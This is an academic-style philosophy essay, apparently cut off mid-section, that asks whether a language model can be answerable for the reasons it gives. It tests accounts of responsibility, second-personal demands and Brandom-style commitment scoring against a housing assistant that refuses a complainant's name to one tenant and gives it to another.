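# Whether a language model can be answerable for the reasons it gives

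## What it means to be answerable, and what a language model is

To be answerable for something is to be open to a legitimate demand for the reasons that justify it, and to be able to meet that demand. A doctor who recommends an operation, for example, is answerable for the recommendation. Other people may ask for the doctor's reasons, dispute them, and expect the doctor to stand by them or give them up. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce text that reads like someone giving reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in such a system can be answerable for that text, or whether the duty to answer falls entirely on the companies that train the models and the organisations that use them.

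Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord, runs an assistant based on a language model, which tenants use to ask about repairs, rent and complaints. A tenant learns that someone has complained about noise from her flat, and she asks the assistant who it was. It refuses to say, citing the complainant's privacy. She replies that he identified himself at a public meeting she missed, but she leaves without the name. The next day, another tenant asks in a new conversation who complained about the first tenant, and the assistant tells him.

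If a human housing officer had done this, the first tenant could go back and ask why. The officer might say that her point about the meeting had persuaded him, in which case he ought to have told her too. He might say that telling the second tenant was a mistake, but then he would still have to defend his refusal against her objection. Or he might point to a difference between the two requests. With the assistant, it is unclear whom she would be asking, because the conversation in which she argued is over and the one that produced the name never contained her argument.

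### Three senses of responsibility

The tenant may well say that somebody is responsible for treating her this way, but "responsible" has several meanings. In the weakest sense, it means only that someone caused an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that a young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. In 1996, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person when it shows something about what that person values. Accountability also involves the demands people make on one another and the adverse treatment that may follow when someone fails to comply, so it raises questions of fairness that attributability does not.

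Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued for a third conception, answerability, between these two. An answerable person is open to assessment for the reasons she takes to justify what she did, while an accountable person is open to sanction, which for Shoemaker includes expressed resentment, public shaming, and anything harsher.

Shoemaker separates attributability from answerability with the example of a serial killer's mother, who cannot stop caring for her son although she judges him to be a worthless human being. Her care reflects a good deal about who she is, so it is attributable to her. But in Shoemaker's view it rests on no judgment about reasons, and she would have no answer if someone demanded that she justify it. He separates answerability from accountability with two versions of a marriage. In the first, George gives Martha carnations every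 anniversary, although she has hinted for years that she wants something else. She is disappointed in him and thinks less of his judgment, but she doesn't seek to sanction him. In the second, George has been having affairs, and Martha swings a golf club at him.

Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the division and holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She doubts that the mother's care is free of reasons, since a mother who gave the baby up at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel it. Smith concedes that she cannot prove this. Her argument about the marriage seems stronger. If Martha loses patience and shouts at George about the carnations, nothing about George or his conduct has changed, so it is hard to see how the kind of responsibility he bears could have changed. Smith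 thinks the golf club reflects how serious the failing was.

Smith may be right about George, who can both explain himself and suffer for what he did. The distinctions are still needed for language models, which could have one of these abilities without the other. Calling the assistant careless with personal data might be accurate even if nothing in the system could answer for the carelessness. A system might produce good justifications on request even though no penalty could affect it. And a company could pay compensation for an output without being able to justify that output.

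Senses of answerability also differ in how much they require. Smith requires only that a demand for justification make sense in principle, whether or not anyone is in a position to make it. The stricter sense, which matters more for the tenant, also requires that whoever she asks be able to meet the demand.

### Causes and reasons

Smith gives "Why are you so short?" as an example of a question that can only be a request for an explanation, because nobody can justify their height. "Why did you refuse?" is ambiguous, because it may be a request for the causes of the refusal or for the considerations in its favour.

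In the tenant's case, a causal reply might be that the developer rewarded the model during training for declining to give out personal information, that the housing association's instructions mentioned confidentiality, and that the tenant phrased her question much like requests that training had discouraged. All of this could be true without showing that the refusal was right. The complainant's privacy, by contrast, is offered in support of the refusal, and it could be a good reason for refusing even if it played no part in producing the text. *Answerability Without Answers*, a 2014 article on rational criticism, describes answering for something as giving reasons that must "at least purport to justify it". By that standard, only the appeal to privacy is an answer.

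The tenant's reply challenges the justification for the refusal. If the man has already told a public meeting that he made the complaint, his privacy counts for less, or perhaps for nothing. Her point does not affect the causal account of the refusal, and an engineer who traced the refusal to a particular batch of training examples would not have answered her objection.

The reasons people give for their judgments can also differ from what caused those judgments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people construct the reasoning afterwards when they need it. Smith does not think this threatens answerability. A person can be answerable without having reflected on her reasons at the time, or even remembering them, as long as she had such reasons and others can reasonably expect her to defend them. So she may still be answerable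 when her explanation does not match the process that led her to act. But Smith also requires that the act reflect the person's own evaluation of reasons, and it is much harder to say whether anything in a language model could serve as such an evaluation.

### The parts of a deployed model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them. Given some text, the procedure calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of one) is. It then selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Keshet (2026) points out in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the selection usually involves some chance, so identical prompts can produce different outputs.

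The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, sets the weights in stages. According to Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, the model usually first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the developer then adjusts it using examples of good responses and ratings from human evaluators. Evaluators tend to reward polite acknowledgements of error, among other things. The weights do not change in ordinary use, so a user's argument does not alter them while she is making it, though a developer may later use conversations as training material.

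An instance is one running use of the model, normally confined to a single conversation or task. Many instances can run from the same weights at once. Each works from its context window, which is the text it can take into account when producing the next token. This text consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the surrounding software has added. In Leighton's example, a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The correction becomes part of the context and changes what the model is likely to write next. If the user starts again with an empty context, the model may repeat the mistake.

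Some products also have stored memory. The software saves notes or passages from earlier conversations and places them in the context of later ones. Products typically keep this memory separate for each user.

The persona is the character that the model presents, such as a named and unfailingly courteous housing assistant. It comes partly from training and partly from the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software puts in the context before the user's first message. The deployer, here the housing association, normally writes the system prompt. Either organisation may also have a written policy on how the model should behave, sometimes with reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) lists system prompts and policy documents among the ways to tell an AI agent what to do. The model receives the system prompt in every conversation, but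 a policy affects the model only if someone trains the model on it, puts it in the context or writes other instructions from it.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is text they produce on the way to an answer, but researchers cannot always read the full trace. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, set out to question nine models about both the reasoning before a verdict and the justification after it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned its trace in encrypted form, so they could not score it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied only summaries. To question a model about its trace, the researchers had to paste the text back in, because traces are typically missing from the conversation history available to the model. An instance may therefore lack its own earlier reasoning even within one conversation.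 Henselmans and colleagues also cite evidence that traces do not reliably reflect the processes behind an output, so even a full trace might not show what caused it.

Unless someone changed them overnight, the weights, persona, system prompt and any written policy were the same for both tenants. But the refusal, the appeal to privacy and the objection about the public meeting were in the first tenant's context window, and because each user had a separate memory, nothing carried them into the second tenant's. The disclosure to the second tenant was therefore not a change of position in response to the first tenant's argument, though it may look like one to her. Different wording or randomness in token selection could have produced it. If the association's records contain both conversations, the staff, rather than the model, can compare them.

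### The argument to be tested

These facts about memory and context feed an argument that many philosophers accept in some form. It has five steps:

1. To give a reason is to make oneself answerable for it.
2. Only something that keeps commitments, and revises them when rightly challenged, can be answerable.
3. Language models do neither.
4. So language models give no reasons of their own.
5. Where people have a claim to reasons, someone must answer, and so developers and deployers must.

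The words "of their own" in the fourth step matter. An actor who says on stage that he killed the king for the good of the country has uttered a reason, but nobody in the audience may ask him to defend it. According to the argument, language models are in a similar position. On this view, the sentence about the complainant's privacy does state a reason, possibly a good one, but the assistant has not given it in the way that an officer would.

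Many writers link giving a reason to being answerable for it. Henselmans and colleagues write that justifying a controversial choice requires taking responsibility, stating one's reasons and letting others legitimately challenge them. The most developed account of the link comes from Robert Brandom's theory of language, which holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment.

The requirement about commitments has two parts that are in tension, because a speaker must keep a commitment while leaving it open to challenge. Henselmans and colleagues take from argumentation theory the observation that dialogue is pointless with a speaker who gives way to anyone who pushes, or with one who never gives way. To answer the tenant well, the officer has to hold on to the privacy reason until he meets a good objection, and then give it up.

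Those who deny that models can do this have different grounds. Leighton accepts that models respond to norms, since they adjust when users correct them, but argues that they do not own what they say. To own it, a system would have to identify earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as binding on what it does later, and take responsibility for resolving conflicts between contexts. Leighton argues that retrieving an old statement from stored memory falls short of this, because the statement only becomes more text that influences the next output. Keshet holds that a model's outputs, like a thermometer's readings, are about things only for the people who read them, so the model has no standpoint from which to undertake a commitment. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that to undertake a commitment is to occupy a social position among others who can challenge and sanction you,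 and that no behaviour shows that a system occupies one.

Which of these grounds one accepts makes a practical difference. Leighton limits the claim to current architectures and training methods, so a system that kept track of its statements across conversations and reconciled them might weaken it. The same system would not affect Fenoglio's view, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the relevant position.

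If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows, because something that gave reasons of its own would be answerable and so would keep and revise commitments, which models by hypothesis do not do. The fifth step does not follow from the other four. A kettle gives no reasons, and nobody has to answer for it when it boils. The fifth step needs the further claim that the tenant is entitled to reasons from someone. It is motivated by a worry about responsibility gaps. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) describes such a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that standard theories can assign and the amount that seems appropriate.

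It also needs a claim about who that someone is. Leighton and Keshet both name users alongside developers and deployers. Baum and colleagues separate the duties of the provider, which must supply a system that people can oversee, from those of the deployer, which must appoint someone competent to oversee it. Under that division, the tenant would take her point about the public meeting to the housing association, which decides what its assistant should keep private. The association might then ask the developer why the assistant did not follow that decision.

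## Being someone to whom a demand for reasons can be addressed

The tenant put her point about the public meeting to the assistant rather than to the housing association. She addressed the assistant as she would have addressed an officer, and expected her point to affect its reply. Philosophers call a demand second-personal when one party addresses it to another and thereby expects a response. People also shout at cars that won't start, so her addressing the assistant does not show that it made sense to do so.

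### The man standing on your foot

Stephen Darwall's 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* contains the best-known account of such demands. Darwall (2007) restates it in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, beginning with a man who is standing on your foot. You could get him to move by making him see that you are in pain, so that he wants the pain to stop. That reason applies to anyone who could relieve you, and a grimace would be enough to convey it. You could instead demand that he get off. He can sensibly accept the demand as a reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make it. If he accepts that authority, he must also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is.

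Darwall defines four ideas in terms of one another. You have authority over someone if that person has a second-personal reason to comply with your valid claims and is responsible to you for doing so. A claim is valid if it falls within that authority, and a second-personal reason is one that comes from a valid claim. You are responsible to someone if that person has the authority to make such claims on you. You may owe them compliance in response, or only proper consideration.

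Darwall thinks that premises containing none of the four ideas in this circle cannot establish a conclusion that contains one. So even if it would be very good for chatbots to explain themselves to tenants, it would not follow, on his account, that any chatbot is answerable to a tenant.

He also imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet, and gives the rule against it the highest priority, but denies that anyone may demand this of him. His conduct is faultless, yet he does not recognise that other people have any claim on him. Training could produce something similar in a language model. An assistant that gave every tenant a reason might only be following a rule about giving reasons, and we could not tell from its record whether it recognised a tenant's authority to ask.

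Asking a question presupposes some authority. In *From the Second Person*, an interview with 3:AM, Darwall observes that his interviewer assumes standing to question him and expects him to treat being asked as some reason to reply. But people cannot demand reasons from just anyone. Everyone ought to reason logically, yet you have no standing to call a stranger to account for bad logic unless something connects you, such as an attempt to work out together what to believe. The tenant's standing is more straightforward, because the association is her landlord and someone has complained about her. That gives her a claim on the association, but it is less clear that it gives her one on the assistant.

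A demand also requires certain capacities of the person it is addressed to. According to Darwall, someone who holds you responsible for ignoring a demand must suppose that you could see it was legitimate, at least once she had pointed this out, and could act on it for that reason. He calls the necessary capacities second-personal competence. By contrast, a friend who advises you to take your medicine can truly say that you have a reason to take it, even if you could never understand why it is good for you. Korsgaard, in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, describes Darwall's account as setting "felicity conditions" for a demand, which determine whether the speaker succeeds in giving the other person a reason at all.

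Darwall applies the condition even to military orders. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups may remind him that refusal means detention. But if she would blame him for refusing, she must think that he could see for himself that he was to blame, and so could make the same demand of himself. Otherwise, her reminder is just a threat. The private might respond to a threat just as promptly, but he would do the push-ups for a different kind of reason.

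For the same reason, the tenant could not learn much if the assistant gave way. Suppose it had told her the man's name after agreeing that he had already identified himself. It might have done so because her point defeated the appeal to privacy, or because it tends to give way whenever users object. It would meet Darwall's condition only if it could recognise her demand as legitimate and govern its conduct accordingly.

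### Reasoning with people and managing them

Darwall's account owes a good deal to Strawson's (1962) lecture on free will and blame, *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson pointed out that when someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. He grouped resentment with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings as participant attitudes, which people have when they are involved with one another. He contrasted these with the objective attitude, in which you see someone as a person to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. You may still pity or fear him, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but "you cannot reason with him" and can only pretend to.

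Strawson also distinguished two ways of letting someone off. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" excuse a particular act but leave the person fully responsible in general. "He's only a child" suggests that he is not, or not yet, someone towards whom resentment is appropriate. If a human officer gave the second tenant the name because he had never heard of the first conversation, his ignorance might excuse him. Excusing the assistant in the same way, because the earlier conversation was not in its context window, assumes that it could otherwise have been at fault. Someone who thinks the assistant is like the young child, or the car, therefore has no need to ask what was in its context window.

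People's actual attitudes do not settle which view is right. Strawson noted that we can look at normal adults objectively for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement, without making them any less responsible. Many people also lose their temper with machines, but that does not make the machines responsible. Strawson thought that participant attitudes as a whole come with human society and need no justification from outside it. That may be a good defence of blaming one another, but it doesn't establish whether we should extend the practice to something new.

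### Answering for one's own judgement

For Darwall, responsibility depends on a relation between two parties. Smith starts with what a person has to answer for, and includes anything rationally connected to the person's judgements about reasons. That covers most beliefs, fears and desires, and many failures to notice things. Someone may consciously hold egalitarian views and still find herself treating a person's race as a reason not to trust him. Smith thinks others can demand that she justify this reaction, despite her egalitarian views.

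Pamela Hieronymi arrives at a similar view by thinking about belief. People cannot believe things at will, but they are still answerable for what they believe. She explains this by saying that to believe something is to have settled a question for oneself. If the housing officer believes that the complainant wants to stay anonymous, he has settled the question of whether the man wants this, so other people may ask him for the reasons that bear on it, even though he never chose to have the belief.

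Unlike Darwall, Smith and Hieronymi require that what a person is asked to justify reflect his judgement. Suppose a train lurches and throws the man onto your foot. The position of his foot reflects no judgement of his, so on their view he has nothing to justify. Your demand that he move his foot is still valid, and he is responsible to you if he ignores it.

On Darwall's account, we are responsible to someone only if they have the authority to make a claim on us. Smith's account has no such requirement. Suppose an officer privately considers the tenant a nuisance but always treats her fairly. Perhaps nobody is entitled to question him about his opinion. For Smith he is still answerable for it, because a demand for his reasons need only make sense in principle.

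Different evidence about the assistant would therefore matter to each account. If researchers found that something in the model represents the complainant's interest in privacy and weighs it against other considerations, it would be more plausible that the refusal expressed a judgement. That finding would not give the tenant any authority over the assistant. And if the refusal expressed no judgement, the association could not change that by announcing that tenants have a right to an answer from its chatbot.

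### Truth, rightness and sincerity

The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas argued that someone who speaks in order to reach an understanding with others implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is right by the norms that apply, and that she means it. Her hearers may challenge any of these claims and demand a justification. When the officer says that he is withholding the name to protect the complainant's privacy, the tenant can reply that the name is already public, that the officer has no right to withhold it, or that privacy is not his real motive.

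Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that a chatbot cannot back up any of these claims as a person can. It has no experience of the world to check the truth against, it doesn't live among people as their peer, and it has no inner states to be sincere about. Monti calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which perform as communicators without being communicative agents. Monti thinks better explanations, such as showing which training sources were most relevant to a statement, would bring chatbots closer to the reciprocity that people expect of one another, but that they would still fall short.

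Monti's argument about truth seems the weakest. If the association connects its assistant to the complaints database, the assistant can check whether someone has complained, which is probably how the officer would find out. The argument about sincerity depends on models having no inner states, which Monti largely takes for granted. The argument about social relations is harder to dismiss, because answering correctly about noise complaints doesn't make the assistant one of the people who have to follow the noise rules.

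Monti also argues that a chatbot cannot contest or revise the norms its developer imposes, such as a ban on certain words. However, a model can write a decent argument against a ban, and a junior officer can't revise the association's privacy policy either. But the officer can raise the matter with his manager, or refuse to apply the policy and accept the consequences.

### Respect between speakers

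Reciprocity is also at the centre of an argument that present-day models cannot assert anything. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses "assertion" narrowly, for speech in which someone passes on knowledge by giving their word. He relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's picture of conversation as a joint activity, in which cooperative speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Such speakers, he argues, have discursive respect for one another. This is a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. His argument has six steps:

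1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models cannot have it.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models cannot assert.

The fourth and fifth steps concern conversations in which everything goes well. Almotahari thinks that in these conversations, the speaker's concern to get things right for the hearer is part of what makes the hearer's trust reasonable. If you found out that a speaker had been indifferent to your question, his word would no longer justify your belief, although you might have other evidence that he was reliable. Liars exploit the practice by appearing to have this concern. Almotahari does not deny that people can learn things from language models, perhaps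 in the way that people learn the time from a clock or monkeys learn of danger from one another's calls.

Almotahari's main argument for the second step is indirect. If you take account of my goals in a joint project and I ignore yours, I am doing what he calls "mooching", which is benefiting from your restraint without contributing my share. So if you have discursive respect for me, I ought to have it for you. If I walk away while you are in the middle of a sentence, I owe you an explanation or an apology, but I owe a model nothing if I close the browser tab while it is still producing its response. Almotahari concludes that the model cannot have had discursive respect for me, because I would then have owed it some in return.

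He knows that some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. He compares them to video-game players who dislike hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't real.

The reciprocity premise is plausible when both speakers have interests, but doubtful when one of them has none. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to take account of someone else's goals, and this definition doesn't require that whoever has the disposition can be wronged. A system could have it without having any interests, and then ignoring the system would be unfair to nobody. He is surely right that most people see nothing wrong with closing the tab, but this may be only because they think the model has no interests, which doesn't settle how much weight the model gives to theirs.

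Almotahari allows some exceptions to reciprocity. An adult may show discursive respect to a very young child or a pet without being able to demand it in return, because the adult is acting as a caretaker and can do more to make the exchange succeed. This exception does not extend well to an assistant that knows far more about housing law than the tenant does, because the tenant, unlike the child, can reciprocate.

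He also considers the suggestion that models have "quasi-respect", a state that does the same job in conversation as respect without being respect in the full human sense. He replies that a state that did the same job would have to create the same duty to reciprocate, and that we have no such duty towards models. He thinks a state that creates no such duty is too unlike respect to support the comparison with human speech.

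This reply conflates two effects of respect. Respect helps one person learn from another, and it gives the respectful speaker a claim to respect in return. Almotahari says the claim arises because respect helps the conversation succeed. Yet when he asks why we owe models no respect, he suggests it is because they lack a particular vulnerability: nobody can make them "feel small" or threaten their cherished picture of themselves. (This differs from vulnerability to sanctions, which other philosophers treat as a condition of assertion.) It is hard to see why a speaker must be capable of hurt feelings to get things right for a hearer. A system without that capacity might still follow the tenant's question closely and adjust its answer to what she needed to know. Quasi-respect of that kind could explain how she learns from the system without giving it any claim to her respect.

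Almotahari also gives a more direct argument for the second step. The argument is that models often produce falsehoods because they are trained to continue text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is true. But that is the objective of the first stage of training, so it cannot by itself show that the finished system is indifferent to whether users get the right answer.

### Demanding answers from a device

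Someone who agrees with Almotahari might still want to ask a machine why it did something. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) points out that people constantly deal with devices but hardly ever with their designers. When a device behaves in a way people can't understand, they lose some of their connection to what happens around them. Tigard proposes giving certain systems "technological answerability", a capacity to recognise people's demands for answers and respond accordingly. He does not think this would make the systems moral agents, and he accepts that they do not have reasons as people do.

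In one of his examples, an elderly woman asks her robotic assistant why the lights have dimmed, and it replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. In another, a listener asks a music app why it recommended a record. The app might reply that the listener had liked similar music, or that the record label had paid to reach listeners like him. Neither user wants a technical explanation of the algorithm.

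Both devices give answers in Tigard's sense, but only the robot's answer is clearly a justification. The record label's payment explains the recommendation without showing that the listener should hear the record. Tigard also counts excuses, apologies and simple acknowledgements as answers, and he says an answer need not give the precise reason something was done. That is harmless when someone asks a friend why he chews with his mouth open, but it could harm the tenant, since a plausible but false reason might satisfy her and stop her from complaining to the association. Tigard acknowledges the risk of deception and says machine answers should remain recognisably different from human ones.

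He wrote before ChatGPT's release, and the assistant in the tenant's case already does much of what he proposed. It recognised her question about the refusal and gave a reason. So it can make sense to ask an assistant for a reason even if it is not a moral agent. But his proposal concerns answers about what a device has just done, and the tenant's grievance is about two conversations, only one of which she took part in. He also doesn't settle how far a device should be able to keep answering if the user disputes its reason. Darwall's conditions matter at that point, because the tenant then expects the assistant to accept her objection if it is sound and act on it.

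### A child, a dog and a script

A parent who asks a four-year-old why he hit his sister is partly managing him and partly treating him as responsible. Strawson described parents' attitude as a compromise that shifts as the child grows, in which "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". This fits Darwall's account if second-personal competence comes in degrees. Tigard similarly says that we adjust our responses to what the other party can understand. Very young children are harder for Almotahari to account for, because they cannot yet do their part in a Gricean conversation. He has to say that they do not assert anything in his narrow sense, even when one correctly tells his father that the dog is in the garden.

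The rehearsals work because they change the child. He remembers being asked, and over several years he learns to ask himself the same question. The tenant's objection had no such effect on the assistant, so language models are not at the same stage as the child. Even if a developer later trained a model on transcripts like hers, that would be the developer's decision and not something the assistant learned from being asked.

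A dog has some of what the assistant seems to lack, since it remembers its owner from one day to the next and can suffer. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, repeats the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog can tell being stumbled over from being kicked. She suggests that the dog may register only whether it needs to fight or flee, whereas people care about how they stand with whoever hurt them. An owner owes her dog decent treatment and can train it to leave shoes alone. But she cannot get it to see that the shoes belong to someone else, so on Darwall's account she can command it effectively but has no demand to address to it. Vulnerability is therefore not enough for answerability, whatever it contributes. The dog also fails Tigard's much less demanding test, since it can't give her an answer.

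Now suppose that the association uses a recorded script instead of a language model. When a tenant asks who complained about her, the recording plays a sentence about privacy. If she asks why, it plays another about the association's policy. A generous reading of Tigard's definition might count even this as responding to a demand for an answer. But when she mentions the public meeting, the recording can only repeat the same sentences, while a good language model can work out how her point bears on the privacy reason and may revise its answer. Almotahari must still say that neither the model nor the recording asserts anything, and Monti that neither is a communicative agent. Their grounds are that respect and a shared social life are absent, and the model's better reply does not change that.

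A human officer may also have to read from the script. While she reads, the words and any duty they create towards the tenant are the association's. But the tenant can interrupt her and say that the man has already given his name. Even if the officer doesn't have permission to reveal it, she can agree that the reason in the script no longer applies and promise to raise it with her manager.

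## Giving a reason as taking on a commitment

Once the officer has agreed that the reason in the script no longer applies, she can't return to it five minutes later. If she tries, the tenant can remind her of what she said, and she will have to explain herself. The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language around changes like this one. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that people who assert something change what others may hold them to. Giving a reason is a further assertion in support of the first, and they must be ready to defend it too.

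### Keeping score

Brandom describes conversation as a game in which participants keep score on one another, tracking which claims each speaker is committed to and which of those he is also entitled to. A speaker must defend, act on or withdraw a claim he is committed to, and has the right to go on making a claim he is entitled to. Someone who insists that the lift will be working by Friday, but is only guessing, is committed to the claim without being entitled to it.

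MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, illustrates the scoring with two people, Jill and Tom. Tom says that boysenberries are red. Jill thinks that anything red is coloured, so she also adds the claim that boysenberries are coloured to his list of commitments, although he never made it. If he has already told her that boysenberries are blue, she keeps both the red and blue claims on his list but treats him as entitled to neither, because commitment to one of two incompatible claims rules out entitlement to the other. If she thinks that their being red is a good reason to believe they are edible, then entitlement to the claim that they are red also entitles him to the claim that they are edible, unless something else on his list conflicts with it.

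Tom's claim that the berries are red is an acknowledged commitment, one he openly accepts. He is also committed to their being coloured, whether or not he notices, and this is a consequential commitment. What follows from a claim depends on the speaker's other commitments. In one of Brandom's examples, "it's red" suggests that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry isn't. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) bases a measure of models' "epistemic stability" on consequential commitments. For example, calling Paris the capital of France commits a model to France's being a sovereign country.

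Speakers can make a claim without first proving it. Wanderer, in *Brandom's Challenges*, explains that a scorekeeper treats them as entitled to what they say until someone gives a reason for doubt. A proper challenge suspends that entitlement. The speaker can regain it by making another claim that supports the first, by referring the challenger to someone else who has asserted it, or by showing that the challenge was improper. A speaker who offers no defence, or a bad one, is still committed to the claim but not entitled to it, and MacFarlane points out that this is what is sanctioned in Brandom's game. Withdrawing the claim removes that commitment and any others that followed from it.

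Regaining a lost entitlement may be harder than this suggests. Schaefer (2016) argues that the relations between claims on which Brandom relies make it impossible, and that Brandom needs to modify them. Any usable version of Brandom's account must allow entitlements to be regained. If the tenant had confused the complainant with someone else who spoke at the meeting, for example, the privacy reason would be as good as it was before she objected.

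An assertion also entitles other people to repeat it and to refer any challenge back to the original speaker, who has in effect offered to justify it on their behalf. Suppose the second tenant repeats the complainant's name to a neighbour. If she asks how he knows, he can tell her to ask the assistant. But her conversation would start without any record of his, and the assistant might refuse to discuss the matter.

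### Defending a claim and taking the blame for it

Brandom recognises only one kind of challenge, an assertion that conflicts with what the speaker said. The tenant's point about the meeting would qualify, since a man who has given his name in public is not keeping it private. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, finds this too narrow. If someone says that Prospero has brought some Prosecco, "How do you know?" calls for a defence at least as clearly as "No, he brought Chianti". A wider notion that includes such questions suits tenants better, because they often lack the facts to contradict what a landlord tells them.

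Marsili divides the commitment people make when they assert something into two parts. The first is accountability, meaning that others may criticise or sanction them if the claim proves false. The second, which is close to answerability, is what he calls discursive responsibility, a duty to defend the claim or take it back when someone legitimately questions it.

A speaker can be open to blame for a false claim without having to defend it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a man at dinner with colleagues says he bets that Maria and Luigi, who haven't come, are in bed together. If someone asks how he knows, he can reply that he was only guessing, so he doesn't have to defend the claim. But if he never invited Maria, and had begged Luigi to stay at the office and finish some paperwork, his colleagues may blame him for a malicious falsehood. By contrast, someone who agrees to argue,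 after Jonathan Swift, that it is commendable to eat children has to defend every claim he makes, but nobody may blame him for its being false.

Like the debater, a language model can defend almost anything it has said. But the tenant never agreed to a debate, and she will act on what the assistant tells her, so she needs someone to be accountable for it. Marsili's definition of assertion requires the same speaker to be able to defend a claim and take the blame for it. If the assistant could only defend the privacy claim, and the association could only take the blame for it, neither would have asserted it.

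### An explicit record

Participants in Brandom's game each keep their own score, and they may disagree. The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin had already proposed a record that is easier to inspect. In the dialogues in his 1970 book *Fallacies*, each participant has a commitment store. Walton and Johnson explain that two participants take turns making moves, such as asserting something or putting forward an argument, and that these moves add propositions to each store or remove them. Hamblin thought of the store as a profile of someone's beliefs that others can reconstruct from what that person has said, and Walton stresses that it is not a state of mind.

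Unlike Brandom's score, the store doesn't automatically include everything that follows from its contents. The contents may also contradict one another, and the rules of the dialogue can then require the participant to resolve the contradiction. The rules for withdrawing commitments matter too. One of Hamblin's systems lets both participants withdraw anything in their stores, as often as they like, by saying "no commitment". An opponent who used this freedom fully could withdraw every concession as soon as it became useful, so nobody could build a case against them.

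A programmer could easily attach a commitment store to a housing assistant. It is less clear whether the assistant would be bound by the store's contents or would just have more text in its context window.

### The tenant's conversation, scored

For the sake of argument, we treat the assistant as a player, and the table below shows its score after each turn. We also assume that it answered the tenant's point about the meeting by repeating that the information was private.

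| Turn | Committed to | Entitled to | Moves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to name the complainant, citing his privacy | His identity is private, so it should not name him to her. By consequence, it should not name him to other tenants in her position | All of this, by default | It need not do anything until someone objects |
| The tenant says that he identified himself at a public meeting | The same | None of it, until it meets her objection | Defend: dispute that he did so. Qualify: drop the claim about privacy, but say that staff never confirm who has complained. Withdraw: accept her point and give the name |
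| The assistant repeats that the information is private | The same | None of it, because repetition doesn't meet the objection | The same |
| The next day it names him to another tenant, *if one speaker gave both answers* | The same, and also that it may name him to a tenant | Neither the refusal nor the disclosure | Defend: point to a relevant difference between the tenants. Qualify: limit the refusal to certain cases, and say why hers is one. Withdraw: give up the refusal and tell her too, or admit that the disclosure was a mistake |
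| The next day it names him to another tenant, *if the answers came from different speakers* | Only that it may name him to a tenant | This, by default | It need not do anything until someone objects |

Strictly, the assistant told the second tenant only that a certain man had complained, which doesn't contradict anything it told the first. The conflict is that it gave out the name after accepting that one shouldn't. Marsili thinks that people who assert something arguably also take on an obligation not to act in ways sharply at odds with it, and the charge of inconsistency depends on such an obligation.

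The last two rows describe the same event. If one speaker gave both answers, the disclosure broke a commitment that was still in force. But two speakers can give different answers without either being inconsistent, just as two strangers can when you ask them for directions. In that case, the complainant could still object to the disclosure on privacy grounds, but his objection would not depend on what anyone had told the first tenant.

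Human officers can fall between these cases. If one officer refuses to give out the name on Monday and another gives it out on Tuesday, neither has contradicted herself, but the tenant can complain to the association because both were speaking for it. A scorekeeper following Brandom's rules updates a list of commitments, but she has to know whose list it is. So before the tenant can accuse the assistant of breaking its word, someone must say what, if anything, carries its commitments from one conversation to the next.

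Under the rules, it also doesn't matter how a speaker arrived at a claim. MacFarlane objects that Tom could vindicate "that apple is ripe" by saying that it is a Winesap and is red, even if he doesn't think these facts support his claim. MacFarlane considers this a fault in a theory that Brandom presents as being about inference. It also means the assistant could keep a perfect score by giving reasons that had no influence on what it did.

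### Three prompts to Claude Sonnet

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried this kind of scoring on a real model. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad extracted four commitments from the answer:

- Autonomous adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
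- AI companions can provide "genuine comfort" and help isolated or socially anxious people.
- They carry real dangers, including dependency, social withdrawal, exploitation of emotional attachment and threats to privacy.
- Outright bans would be disproportionate, and governments should instead regulate through measures such as age limits and data protection.

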